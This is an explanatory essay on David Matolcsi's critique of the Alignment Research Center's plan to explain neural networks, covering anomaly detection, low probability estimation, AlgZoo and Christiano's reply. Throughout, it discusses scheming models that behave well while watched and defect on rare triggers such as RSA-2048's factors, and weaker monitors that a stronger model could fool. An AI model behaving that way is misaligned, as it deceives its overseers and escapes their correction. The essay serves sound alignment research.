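# David Matolcsi's critique of the Alignment Research Center's plan to explain neural networks

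## ARC's plan and why one of its researchers came to doubt it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Its central project is to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, in a mathematical form that a computer can use, and then to use these explanations to catch dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. In spring 2025 David Matolcsi, who had left ARC that January, published *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a sequence of three posts on the forum LessWrong about the problems he saw in this project. In the first post, he argues that ARC had no workable way to find the explanations and little idea what such a method would look like. The other two posts cover how ARC would use the explanations if it had them.

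Matolcsi began working at ARC as a theoretical researcher in October 2023. By the time he published, he had a job at the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, and he wrote in a personal capacity. ARC supported him in writing the posts, although they are mostly negative, and in 2025 it linked to them on its blog, recommending them to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans. ARC's better-known evaluations team, now the separate organisation METR, was not involved.

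### A diamond in a vault

ARC explains the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through cameras. If someone steals the diamond and feeds the cameras a false picture, people see the same thing as if the diamond were still there. Training that rewards good camera pictures therefore gives the system the same reward in both cases. But a capable system may well represent internally that the diamond is gone. ELK is the problem of training such a system to report the information it represents internally, rather than what a person looking at the cameras would think.

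Deceptive alignment, also called scheming, is a related danger. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own, detects that it is in training, and behaves well as long as that serves the goal. It stops behaving well once it detects that training is over. More tests of the same kind do not help much, because a scheming model would behave well in those too.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes to address both dangers by examining the reasons behind a model's output. ARC would take a large set of cases in which nobody tampered with the cameras and find out why the model predicts a picture of a diamond in them. The reason might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture does not change, but the old explanation no longer covers it, since no single arrangement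 of atoms stayed in place. The explanation has to be based on the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its inputs. It can't just be that training rewarded the model for predicting good pictures, because that would be true of a deceptive model too.

### How ARC meant to find the explanations

In late 2022 ARC divided the work into three tasks: defining formally what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a given instance of a behaviour falls under its explanation. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), ARC gave some grounds for optimism about the definition and the checking. But it wrote that there is "no simple intuitive story" for why finding explanations should be tractable, and identified this task as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. Matolcsi's first post is about this task.

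The plan he describes in 2025 starts with a formal language for what ARC calls heuristic explanations, or heuristic arguments. These are formal arguments that fall short of proof, which ARC considers too strict a standard for neural networks. A heuristic explanation may, for example, treat two quantities as independent because nothing suggests a link between them, and a better argument can later overturn it.

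The next part of the plan is a loss function, a formula that scores how good a candidate explanation is. Developers already train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower a loss, and ARC hoped to find explanations in much the same way. While the developer trained the model, a second process would train the explanation. ARC would set the compute for this process as a percentage of the model's own training compute. That percentage is the "alignment tax", the extra compute a developer would have to use, and ARC hoped to keep it small enough for developers to accept.

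The explanation has to start with pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. Matolcsi thought that developers probably still used most of their training compute on this stage. The explanation would therefore first account for the model's success at predicting text, and during later training ARC would convert it into an explanation of something more specific, such as why an AI's actions lead the cameras to show a diamond. Matolcsi grants that this could work in theory, since a little further training turns a pre-trained model's general abilities into particular ones, and explanations might be adapted in the same way. He still found the commitment daunting. Also, if a laboratory only keeps refining an old base model, ARC has no pre-training run to follow. As he understood ARC's position, that could be fatal to the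 plan, and ARC might have to ask the laboratory to train a new model from scratch.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which parts of a network do what, usually in terms a researcher can follow. ARC gave up this readability on purpose, because it wanted a method that would keep working as models grew, and such a method could not rely on people understanding everything inside them. The day-to-day work was still similar enough that Matolcsi used to describe his job to outsiders as basically mechanistic interpretability, only more principled and, he hoped, easier to scale and automate. Because people could not judge an explanation by reading it, ARC needed another way to show that it was good enough. Its answer was to use explanations automatically in two tasks.

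### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging cases where a model's output looks normal but arises for a different reason than usual. In its 2022 post, ARC defines the task using a function f that combines a model with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. Over a trusted set of inputs, f varies around an average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the detector must judge how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation in the trusted set, and how much comes from something new. An input that looks ordinary can still be anomalous if the model handles it differently.

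The same detector might catch a scheming model. In training, such a model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it stops answering honestly, its answers vary with its strategy instead, and ARC hoped the detector would flag this change of mechanism.

In the companion post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi doubts that "the usual reason" can separate harm from harmless novelty. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but nothing like this happened in the trusted cases, so the detector may raise the alarm over an honest defence. ARC agreed that such false alarms would occur. Matolcsi expected them whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. Broadening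 the definition of a usual reason would reduce false alarms, but a scheming AI might then go undetected, because it betrays its operators for the same reason it has always acted, to gain power in the long run.

To tell tampering from protection, ARC proposed deleting some of the AI's planned actions and predicting what the cameras would then show. This might expose tampering because half-finished tampering leaves one camera showing a diamond and another showing none, while half-finished protection at worst leaves every camera showing an empty vault. Matolcsi calls the idea clever, but he could not see why it needed heuristic explanations. It also fails if the robber is the one tampering, because an honest AI that protects only half the cameras leaves the robber free to tamper with the rest, and the cameras then disagree.

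ARC also worked on an easier version called safe distillation. It assumes a slow, trusted model whose answers define what counts as normal. The goal is to detect when a fast, untrusted model would answer differently, without running the slow one. Matolcsi gives a counterexample from chess, in which the slow model searches all possible continuations and the fast one is a trained network. The two often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine matching the network's internal activity to parts of the search.

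Matolcsi worried less about any of these cases than about ARC having nothing close to a working algorithm. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote for himself rather than for ARC, later supported him on this point. It lists MAD as an optional ingredient of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Winer thinks a working version would solve deceptive alignment, but nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He doubts that anyone at ARC can spell out how MAD would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible.

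### Low probability estimation

The other task, low probability estimation (LPE), is to estimate how often a model does something too rare to appear in random samples. Suppose a program can judge whether an action is catastrophic, and there is enough compute to run the model and this program on 10,000 inputs. If no catastrophe turns up, the true rate could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion, and sampling cannot distinguish between these rates. ARC hoped to work out the rate from the model's structure. One simple approach is to break a rare event into several less rare conditions that must hold together, treat them as independent where possible, and multiply their probabilities. Developers could use the result to estimate real risk, or as a training signal, adjusting the model to lower the estimated rate.

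Matolcsi's first objection in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) is to multiplying probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose a model turns dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three appearing together would be eight in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones, and that correlation is a fact about people that the model's weights need not contain.

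Using the estimated risk as a training signal avoids the need for an accurate picture of real prompts, but a scheming model may misbehave only on very rare inputs. Christiano's old example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that no one has factored it yet. Test inputs that people construct beforehand are astronomically unlikely to contain those factors, so the estimated risk is too small to distinguish from noise, and training to reduce it changes nothing. ARC acknowledged the problem and, as far as Matolcsi knew, had no solution.

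He also doubted that good estimates were possible. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random dictionary words, replies with at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he did not see how anyone could add up their probabilities. ARC's usual answer was that the estimate need only be as good as the model's knowledge. After a year of trying, Matolcsi could not say what that meant. If it means the probability that a scheming model internally assigns to its trigger, then extracting that probability is another case of the ELK problem.

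ARC had little experimental evidence for its plan in 2025. In small language models, its method did worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias. Methods that use the network's internals did do better than naive sampling, according to the summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice president of research. The team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 said the objections he found strongest included false alarms in MAD and estimates "lost in the noise" in LPE.

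Matolcsi had more hope for MAD, which he thought might at least yield some useful detection techniques, but ARC has instead pursued LPE. According to Winer, ARC aims to track structure as it enters the weights during training, use an estimator to turn that structure into an estimate of something like the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Because this plan uses LPE as a training signal, the RSA-2048 example applies to it more directly than the nanobot example does.

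### The odds, and how far to trust the witness

By Matolcsi's account, people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. He gave it about 0%, though he was nervous about how that would sound. His stated reason was that, given the stakes, any higher figure would have pushed him into staying at ARC. He calls this "Pascal-mugging", after the philosophical puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dictates a person's decisions. This is a reason not to act on small probabilities, but it isn't evidence of how small this one is, so his 0% is better read as an explanation of why he left than as an estimate of the plan's chances. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who came back as executive director that year, gives about a 10% chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the group's labour obsolete, which is at the bottom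 of the range Matolcsi reported.

The better reason for Matolcsi's pessimism is the gap between ARC's plan and its results. He worries that parts of the plan may be impossible, but most of his concerns are that it is extremely ambitious and that ARC had almost no results. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic. The empirical and mathematical team was laying bricks at the Liverpool end by studying tiny networks, while the conceptual researchers were already paving the road in New York by discussing how to use explanations whose form nobody knew. He adds that other members of the team were less pessimistic about the gap.

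He still thought the research might produce something useful. He compared this possibility to sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into simpler components, which came out of mechanistic interpretability but did not solve alignment. If ARC produced only results of that kind, he wrote, people should judge it by the ordinary standards of interpretability research and not hold the failed larger plan against it.

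Matolcsi says his posts probably contain serious misrepresentations of ARC's agenda. Soon after joining, he volunteered to write public explanations of it, but he kept putting this off because he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest vision of it. He still hadn't managed to when he left. When he reports that ARC has no solution to a problem, he is fairly sure only that there was no simple and clearly compelling one, because he would have heard of it during a year of long conversations. His account is therefore better evidence of what ARC could explain to its own staff by January 2025 than of what Christiano and Xu had in mind. The agenda has also changed since then. Winer says that much of what ARC now considers central is missing from the posts, above all the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about estimating a network's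 behaviour from its structure at least as well as sampling can.

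## Whether short explanations exist and can be found

ARC's plan starts from the belief that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation that, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement of the fact. This is the no-coincidence principle, a name that comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. A neural network is a mathematical object, so the principle should also cover surprising facts about networks, such as the fact that a particular one nearly always gives the right answer.

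### Primes, matrices and circuits

Matolcsi's main example of such an explanation concerns twin primes, primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many of these pairs. Matolcsi expects any proof to be extremely long, but a rough argument for the conjecture is short. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime (ln is the natural logarithm), or about one in 14 near a million. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². Adding up these probabilities for n up to one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

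But n and n + 2 are not independent. If n is odd, so is n + 2, so the chance that both are odd is 1/2 rather than 1/4, which doubles the estimate. If the two were independent, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 would be (2/3)², or 4/9. The true chance is 1/3, because only one of the three possible remainders of n works for both numbers, and this multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For each larger prime p, the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)². Together, these factors multiply the estimate by about 1.32, which raises it to roughly 8,250 pairs. The actual number below one million is 8,169, about 1% lower. The estimate grows without limit as the range grows, which is the reason to expect infinitely many pairs.

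The first version of this argument was wrong by almost a quarter, and a better argument explained why. According to ARC's Mike Winer, ARC claims only that whenever a heuristic argument fails, a more sophisticated one would let people understand the failure, not that every heuristic argument is correct. This makes the principle hard to refute, because whenever a fact lacks an explanation, ARC can reply that nobody has found one yet.

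Matolcsi finds the principle dubious, though at least somewhat plausible. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has created a formal language for them as logicians did for proofs. He thinks creating one would be revolutionary. ARC's own attempts, mainly a 2022 paper on when to presume that two quantities are independent, had made little progress, and by 2025 the project was a low priority for ARC. Without such a language, people can't measure how long an explanation is. Matolcsi's colleagues argued with him over cases such as the Basel problem, which asks for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. The sum is π²/6, and he wasn't convinced that the simplest explanation of this fact is as simple as the fact itself.

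Matolcsi worries more about the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. A rough count like the one for twin primes suggests that the conjecture is false. Two random rows of length 668 agree in exactly half their places about 3% of the time, and a grid of that size has 222,778 pairs of rows. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of that size would be below 2^−670,000. Yet mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, and ARC could not find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi thinks ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found, and he calls this an awkward belief to build an alignment agenda on.

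For years, 668 was the smallest size for which nobody had found a Hadamard matrix. In August 2026, researchers using Anthropic's model Claude found matrices for all the missing sizes below 2,000. This rules out a counterexample in that range, but it doesn't explain why a matrix should exist for every size the conjecture covers. If anything, the result makes ARC's position more awkward, because it is now harder to hope that the conjecture is false.

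ARC has also stated a computational no-coincidence conjecture, which is precise enough to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which rearrange strings of bits so that each output comes from exactly one input. Suppose a circuit acts on 3n bits. A random rearrangement would send about 2^n of the inputs that end in n zeros to outputs that also end in n zeros, so a circuit that does this for none of them would be a huge coincidence. ARC conjectures that some fast checking algorithm accepts a short explanation for every circuit with this property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. In 2025 Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed wide neural networks with random weights as another setting for the conjecture, but did not prove it. Even a proof would only show that short explanations exist, and ARC would still have to find them.

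### AlgZoo and the test Matolcsi set

In 2025 ARC was studying small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, where the correct answer follows from a rule and the explanation doesn't need any facts about the world. Matolcsi said that year that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if ARC found one method that explained several networks trained on different tasks of this kind, and that he would then have hope that the method could work in realistic cases. If ARC explained networks for only one task, he would still be impressed, but would want to see the details before changing his mind much.

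ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a public collection of such networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. It draws on work by Matolcsi and others. ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, a task it calls second argmax. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each. ARC counts a network as explained if it can deduce the network's accuracy from the weights. It calls this deduction a mechanistic estimate and compares it with random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and counts the correct answers.

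The smallest network ARC describes has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. It divides the plane of possible inputs into a few regions, and in each region its output is a linear function of the input. ARC checked the regions one by one and found that errors come only from two regions where a pair of coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000. From that difference, ARC calculated an error rate very close to the measured one in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

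The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would already take too many steps to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands this network.

ARC could only partly explain the third network, which has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One stores roughly the largest number so far, and others compute the largest number when one particular entry is left out. This is useful because the second-largest number is the largest of those that remain once the top one is removed. ARC built a network by hand that works this way and is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22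 hidden neurons. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in the handmade version. ARC never turned its partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, and it says that an estimate as good as sampling would be a major research breakthrough. It set this as an open challenge, and its blog had no follow-up by 12 November 2026.

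So ARC has not passed Matolcsi's test. Its explanations cover one task, and researchers worked them out largely by hand. ARC describes this work as a warm-up for a method that an algorithm could carry out, so ARC's failure on the third network doesn't show that such a method is impossible. But language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, and ARC considers fully understanding AlgZoo's tiny networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

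### The matching sampling principle

ARC had already compared its methods with sampling in its 2024 experiment on small language models, where importance sampling did better. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often such a model would produce a particular rare word fragment. ARC's preferred method fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and used the tail of that distribution to estimate the fragment's probability. Matolcsi read the experiment as a negative result, because importance sampling doesn't need an explanation of the model.

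A year later, ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gave the research a more definite target, the matching sampling principle (MSP). ARC illustrates it with a catastrophe detector, a program that judges whether a model's output is catastrophic. Suppose the detector raises the alarm only when three conditions hold together, each condition holds once in a million cases, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of an alarm is then 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

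The principle itself is more modest, because some networks have too little structure for anyone to do much better than sampling. Let M be a network with weights θ, and split its input into a context c and a remainder x. The goal is to estimate the network's average output over random x in a given context. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for any error tolerance ε:

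- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
- The squared error of G, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is the error one would expect from 1/ε² samples.
- G is mechanistic.

ARC added the context because, if there were only one average to estimate, π could contain the answer. But π is too short to contain the answers for every possible context.

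"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that the estimator may not assume that inputs it hasn't tried behave like those it has. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then runs 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the 1s has to answer 100/2^n, because it still estimates an average of 0 for the inputs it hasn't tried.

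Sampling can detect a pattern without identifying its cause. ARC argues that this rule still doesn't put the estimator at a disadvantage, because a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause, and the explanation can point to it. For example, suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 only 49% of the time, although a simple argument predicts 50%. If the circuit depends only on the first ten bits, the explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits. *Competing with sampling* presents this reasoning as an intuition, not a proof. The reasoning also depends on the no-coincidence principle, so doubts about the Hadamard conjecture extend to the MSP.

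The basic principle only requires that a good explanation exists. In ARC's "train and explain" version, every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that observes the same training run and takes at most a constant factor longer. If explaining takes as much computation as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe. Observing the training matters because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the finished code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. Winer gives this as ARC's reason for recording structure while training builds it into the weights.

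### Results for random networks

ARC first succeeded with random half-spaces. Each random vector divides space in two, and the problem is to estimate the fraction of directions that lie on the correct side of every division. ARC's algorithm adds one division at a time, each time replacing the result with the closest simple polynomial. It can then calculate the final polynomial's average exactly. The same approach works for estimating how often random inputs satisfy a random logical formula.

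The main result is about multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function to every neuron. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular network with random weights without running any inputs through it. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. They describe the distribution by its cumulants, which are the mean, the variances and covariances, and higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. They track these only up to some order K.

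For networks of fixed depth whose nonlinear functions are polynomials, they prove that the algorithm beats sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, as long as the error target is small enough. In experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, the algorithm did worse than sampling. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, it also estimated the probabilities of rare events, as low as one in 570,000, to within 30%. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,700.

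Depth remained a problem in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest that ARC ran with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants could use any method to estimate the outputs of random networks with a fixed amount of computation. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and its best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, attributes the problem to small errors in the estimated mean that add up from layer to layer. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32.

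For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The change had a large effect. 504aldo, a contestant then ranked about tenth, reported in *Everything we tried* (2026) that cumulant methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on these networks. ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the allowed computation, so 504aldo had to compress it, and also fitted some of the constants to eight sample networks. According to AIcrowd, the final ranking depends on networks that contestants have not seen, and the results are due on 15 November 2026. The contest so far supports ARC's claim for wide, fairly shallow networks. Wu and colleagues themselves list as an open problem whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep ones.

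### Trained networks are harder

The networks in all these results have random weights, so they have no learned structure for π to explain, and ARC leaves π empty. The results show that an estimator can beat sampling on such networks. They don't test whether ARC can find an explanation of learned structure, which was Matolcsi's main doubt.

ARC came closest to such a test with a network that has one very wide hidden layer, with random weights in the first layer and trained weights in the second. Training can make the high-order cumulants the largest, so an algorithm that ignores them may fail. ARC instead writes the network's output as a polynomial and stores the coefficients in π, and it believes it can learn them as the network trains. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared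 with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because their method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the weights stop being random as soon as training begins. They suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work.

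ARC is betting that it can start with random networks and adapt the method to each step of training. Winer wrote in mid-2026 that ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", meaning a problem in which ARC has to identify structure and pass it to an estimator. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag.

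### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reduces the plan to two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He points out that when a computation's result has surprised the mathematicians and physicists analysing it, they have eventually understood it in essentially every case. By contrast, we can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing the model. Christiano thinks this is only because the model is so much more complex, and that the first bet is very likely to be correct.

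The second bet, which Christiano considers much riskier, is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and have also explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones, and Christiano hopes it can find the explanations too, though he puts the chance at less than 50-50. AlgZoo is evidence against the second bet, since a network with 432 parameters is easy to train but has so far been too hard for ARC to explain. The evidence is limited because people did most of that work by hand, and Christiano is betting on an automated search that nobody yet knows how to set up.

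His overall estimate of about 10% is lower than his odds on either bet, because ARC's most ambitious goals also include making the methods work on real-world data and answering questions that sampling can't. He still thinks the work is worth doing, since he expects it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he also sees a significant probability that the team will find out within 6 to 12 months.

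## Deciding what to explain inside a network

Even if gradient descent can find explanations, ARC still has to decide what to explain. A language model's behaviour contains far more facts than anyone could explain, and most of them have nothing to do with safety. This problem worried Matolcsi more than any other. While he worked at ARC, the team often postponed its hardest questions until it could deal with what it called empirical regularities. He came to think that this might be the central question of the agenda and the point where it was most likely to fail.

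### Facts with no explanation inside the network

If someone types "Barack", the early language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama", because "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in its training data. An explanation of the network has to accept this empirical regularity as a brute fact. The regularity has historical causes, such as Obama's victory in the 2008 US presidential election, the politics of the time and the earlier events that shaped them, but the network contains only a trace of its training data.

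Once ARC accepts some patterns this way, it needs a reason not to accept others. Suppose a model behaves nicely in every test where the prompt asks it to. If ARC attributed this to another regularity in the training data, the explanation would be easy to produce but useless, because a scheming model also behaves nicely in tests.

The ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 hoped to set aside the problem of empirical regularities for a while. He thought a formal framework for heuristic arguments that convincingly applied to neural networks would be useful for something, whatever became of MAD and LPE. Matolcsi asked for an application that didn't depend on solving the problem. After talking to others, the researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid it, because any model that might pose a real danger will have learned from real data. The only exception they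 thought of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which they didn't find compelling. He still thought regularities would be easier to handle once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but he now saw some value in studying both at once.

### A loss function and a budget

In 2025 ARC imagined a loss function that would score how important each fact was to explain, rather than a sharp line between brute facts and facts that need explaining. A search with a fixed compute budget would begin with whatever was most important and easiest to explain, then build up the rest piece by piece. ARC hoped that by the time the budget ran out, the explanation would cover every part of the model's behaviour that could hide deception. The problem of deciding how to use the budget is called capacity allocation.

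For this to work, "Obama" after "Barack" has to function almost like an axiom, so that the search gains nothing by explaining it further. The claim that the model behaves nicely in tests, however, has to be easy to break down into other claims. If the model is scheming, the search should find that this claim follows from two others, that the model wants power and that pretending to be nice in tests helps it get power. Finding this should improve the loss. Matolcsi saw no way to get from ARC's technical proposals, which modelled the activity inside small networks, to a formal language with these properties, and he doubted that such a language was possible.

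Matolcsi's main example is about gravity. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts in its decisions, but has no theory that connects them. An explanation of its behaviour has to include both facts. By most intuitive standards, the explanation would be better if it derived them from a single law. A loss function that rewards depth would therefore push the search to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. This could take arbitrarily more compute than training the model, and the available compute may run out before the search reaches anything related to deception. But if the loss function doesn't reward depth, nothing pushes the search to find the reasons for the model's good behaviour in tests.

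ARC could explain only the model's thinking and leave out its knowledge of the world. Matolcsi didn't think this would help much, because the two are probably hard to separate and some knowledge of the world matters for safety. For example, to estimate how likely a model is to come across a signal to start a coup, ARC would need to explain what the model has learned about the situations it will be used in. Like human psychology, the model's thinking may also be full of things the model can't explain, and the search could waste its budget on those just as easily as on physics.

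ARC therefore seemed to need a loss function that rewards only explanations the model itself has. Matolcsi worried that this idea relied too much on thinking of the model as a person, and might not make sense. He also couldn't see how ARC would develop such a loss function from its work on tiny second argmax networks, since it is meaningless to ask what networks that small understand.

### Working backwards from a catastrophe

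ARC's other idea was to define what counts as a catastrophe and use that definition to guide the search. Most of its theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there assumed a catastrophe detector, C, that is reliable but too slow to run on every action. If C were fast, the developer could simply block every action it flagged. Such a detector has some plausibility, because a weaker model T that people trust might correctly judge the actions of a stronger model U if T had much longer to reason about each action than U did. ARC later suggested building a detector from several copies of GPT-5 that carefully investigate whether a model is doing anything suspicious.

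ARC would then treat U and C as a single network and try to explain why it so rarely outputs "catastrophic". ARC hoped to pass a signal backwards from C's output, through C and into U, to find the parts of U that matter for the answer. The search for an explanation could then ignore the rest.

Matolcsi objects that nobody knew how to pass the signal back, and he felt that ARC was not much closer to solving capacity allocation with C than without it. The assumption also requires T to remain trustworthy while it deliberates for a very long time, perhaps as a huge bureaucracy of copies debating one another, and he remembered only a vague proposal for checking this. ARC points out that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. It saw the assumption mostly as an intermediate step that it would later do without.

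In the comments on Matolcsi's post, a reader asked whether ARC could avoid brute facts by making the whole question formal. A generative network could turn random numbers into inputs, the model would act on them, and the detector would evaluate the results, so everything ARC had to explain would be a computation. Matolcsi replied that the generator would have learned from real data, and that the search might waste compute explaining why the generator produces the inputs it does. The reader pointed out that if explaining a network takes only a little more compute than training it, ARC could explain the generator too. Matolcsi accepted this, but the two agreed that ARC would then have to explain another network trained on real data, which was the original problem.

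### Letting gradient descent decide

Another commenter argued that the same objections would seem to rule out language models. A model doesn't have enough parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so it has to compress these facts into something more general. Yet it has to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Developers only train the model to reduce its loss, and gradient descent determines which facts it memorises and which it compresses.

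On this view, ARC doesn't have to design the trade-offs either. It needs a loss function for explanations that parallels training, so that the search treats a fact as brute only where gradient descent did. The commenter expected this to expose deception, because a deceptive model deceives intentionally. Its good behaviour is therefore not a brute fact from the model's perspective, and a parallel search would not treat it as one.

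Matolcsi was still unconvinced. He said that if gradient descent roughly favours simple models that fit the data, it is unsurprising that it allocates capacity well. But a preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming. The search for explanations has to explain scheming reliably, even though scheming doesn't affect the model's performance and explaining it doesn't make things simpler. It also has to devote nothing to all the other things that don't affect performance. Gradient descent never had to do this, so copying it doesn't show how ARC could do it.

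Matolcsi may be too quick to call scheming irrelevant to performance. In a scheming model, the decision to play along is part of how the model gets a low loss, so an explanation that derives the loss from the weights has to include that decision. *Returning to ARC* relies on a similar idea: understanding why a model's predictions are good in training would let people predict when they would get worse, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. But a search on a limited budget can stop at the fact that the model answers truthfully, because the motive behind the answers makes no difference on the training examples. The analogy with gradient descent therefore works much better for a complete explanation than for the partial one ARC was planning in 2025.

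### Christiano's reply

In 2026 Christiano answered Matolcsi's post point by point. He agreed that ARC lacked a clear view of capacity allocation in 2025. At the time, it expected to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano calls this scary because it is hard to say why ARC shouldn't then also accept without explanation that the model tells the truth.

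ARC has since changed its position and now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, accepting brute facts only about data that come from an unknown source. For example, when a chess model plays a particular opponent, ARC should be able to deduce how much less likely the model is to win if it loses its queen (Christiano's made-up figure is 96.2%), and deduce it more accurately than by playing out a number of games. This also makes the plan easier to test, because if ARC fails on such a system, it can't blame an empirical regularity.

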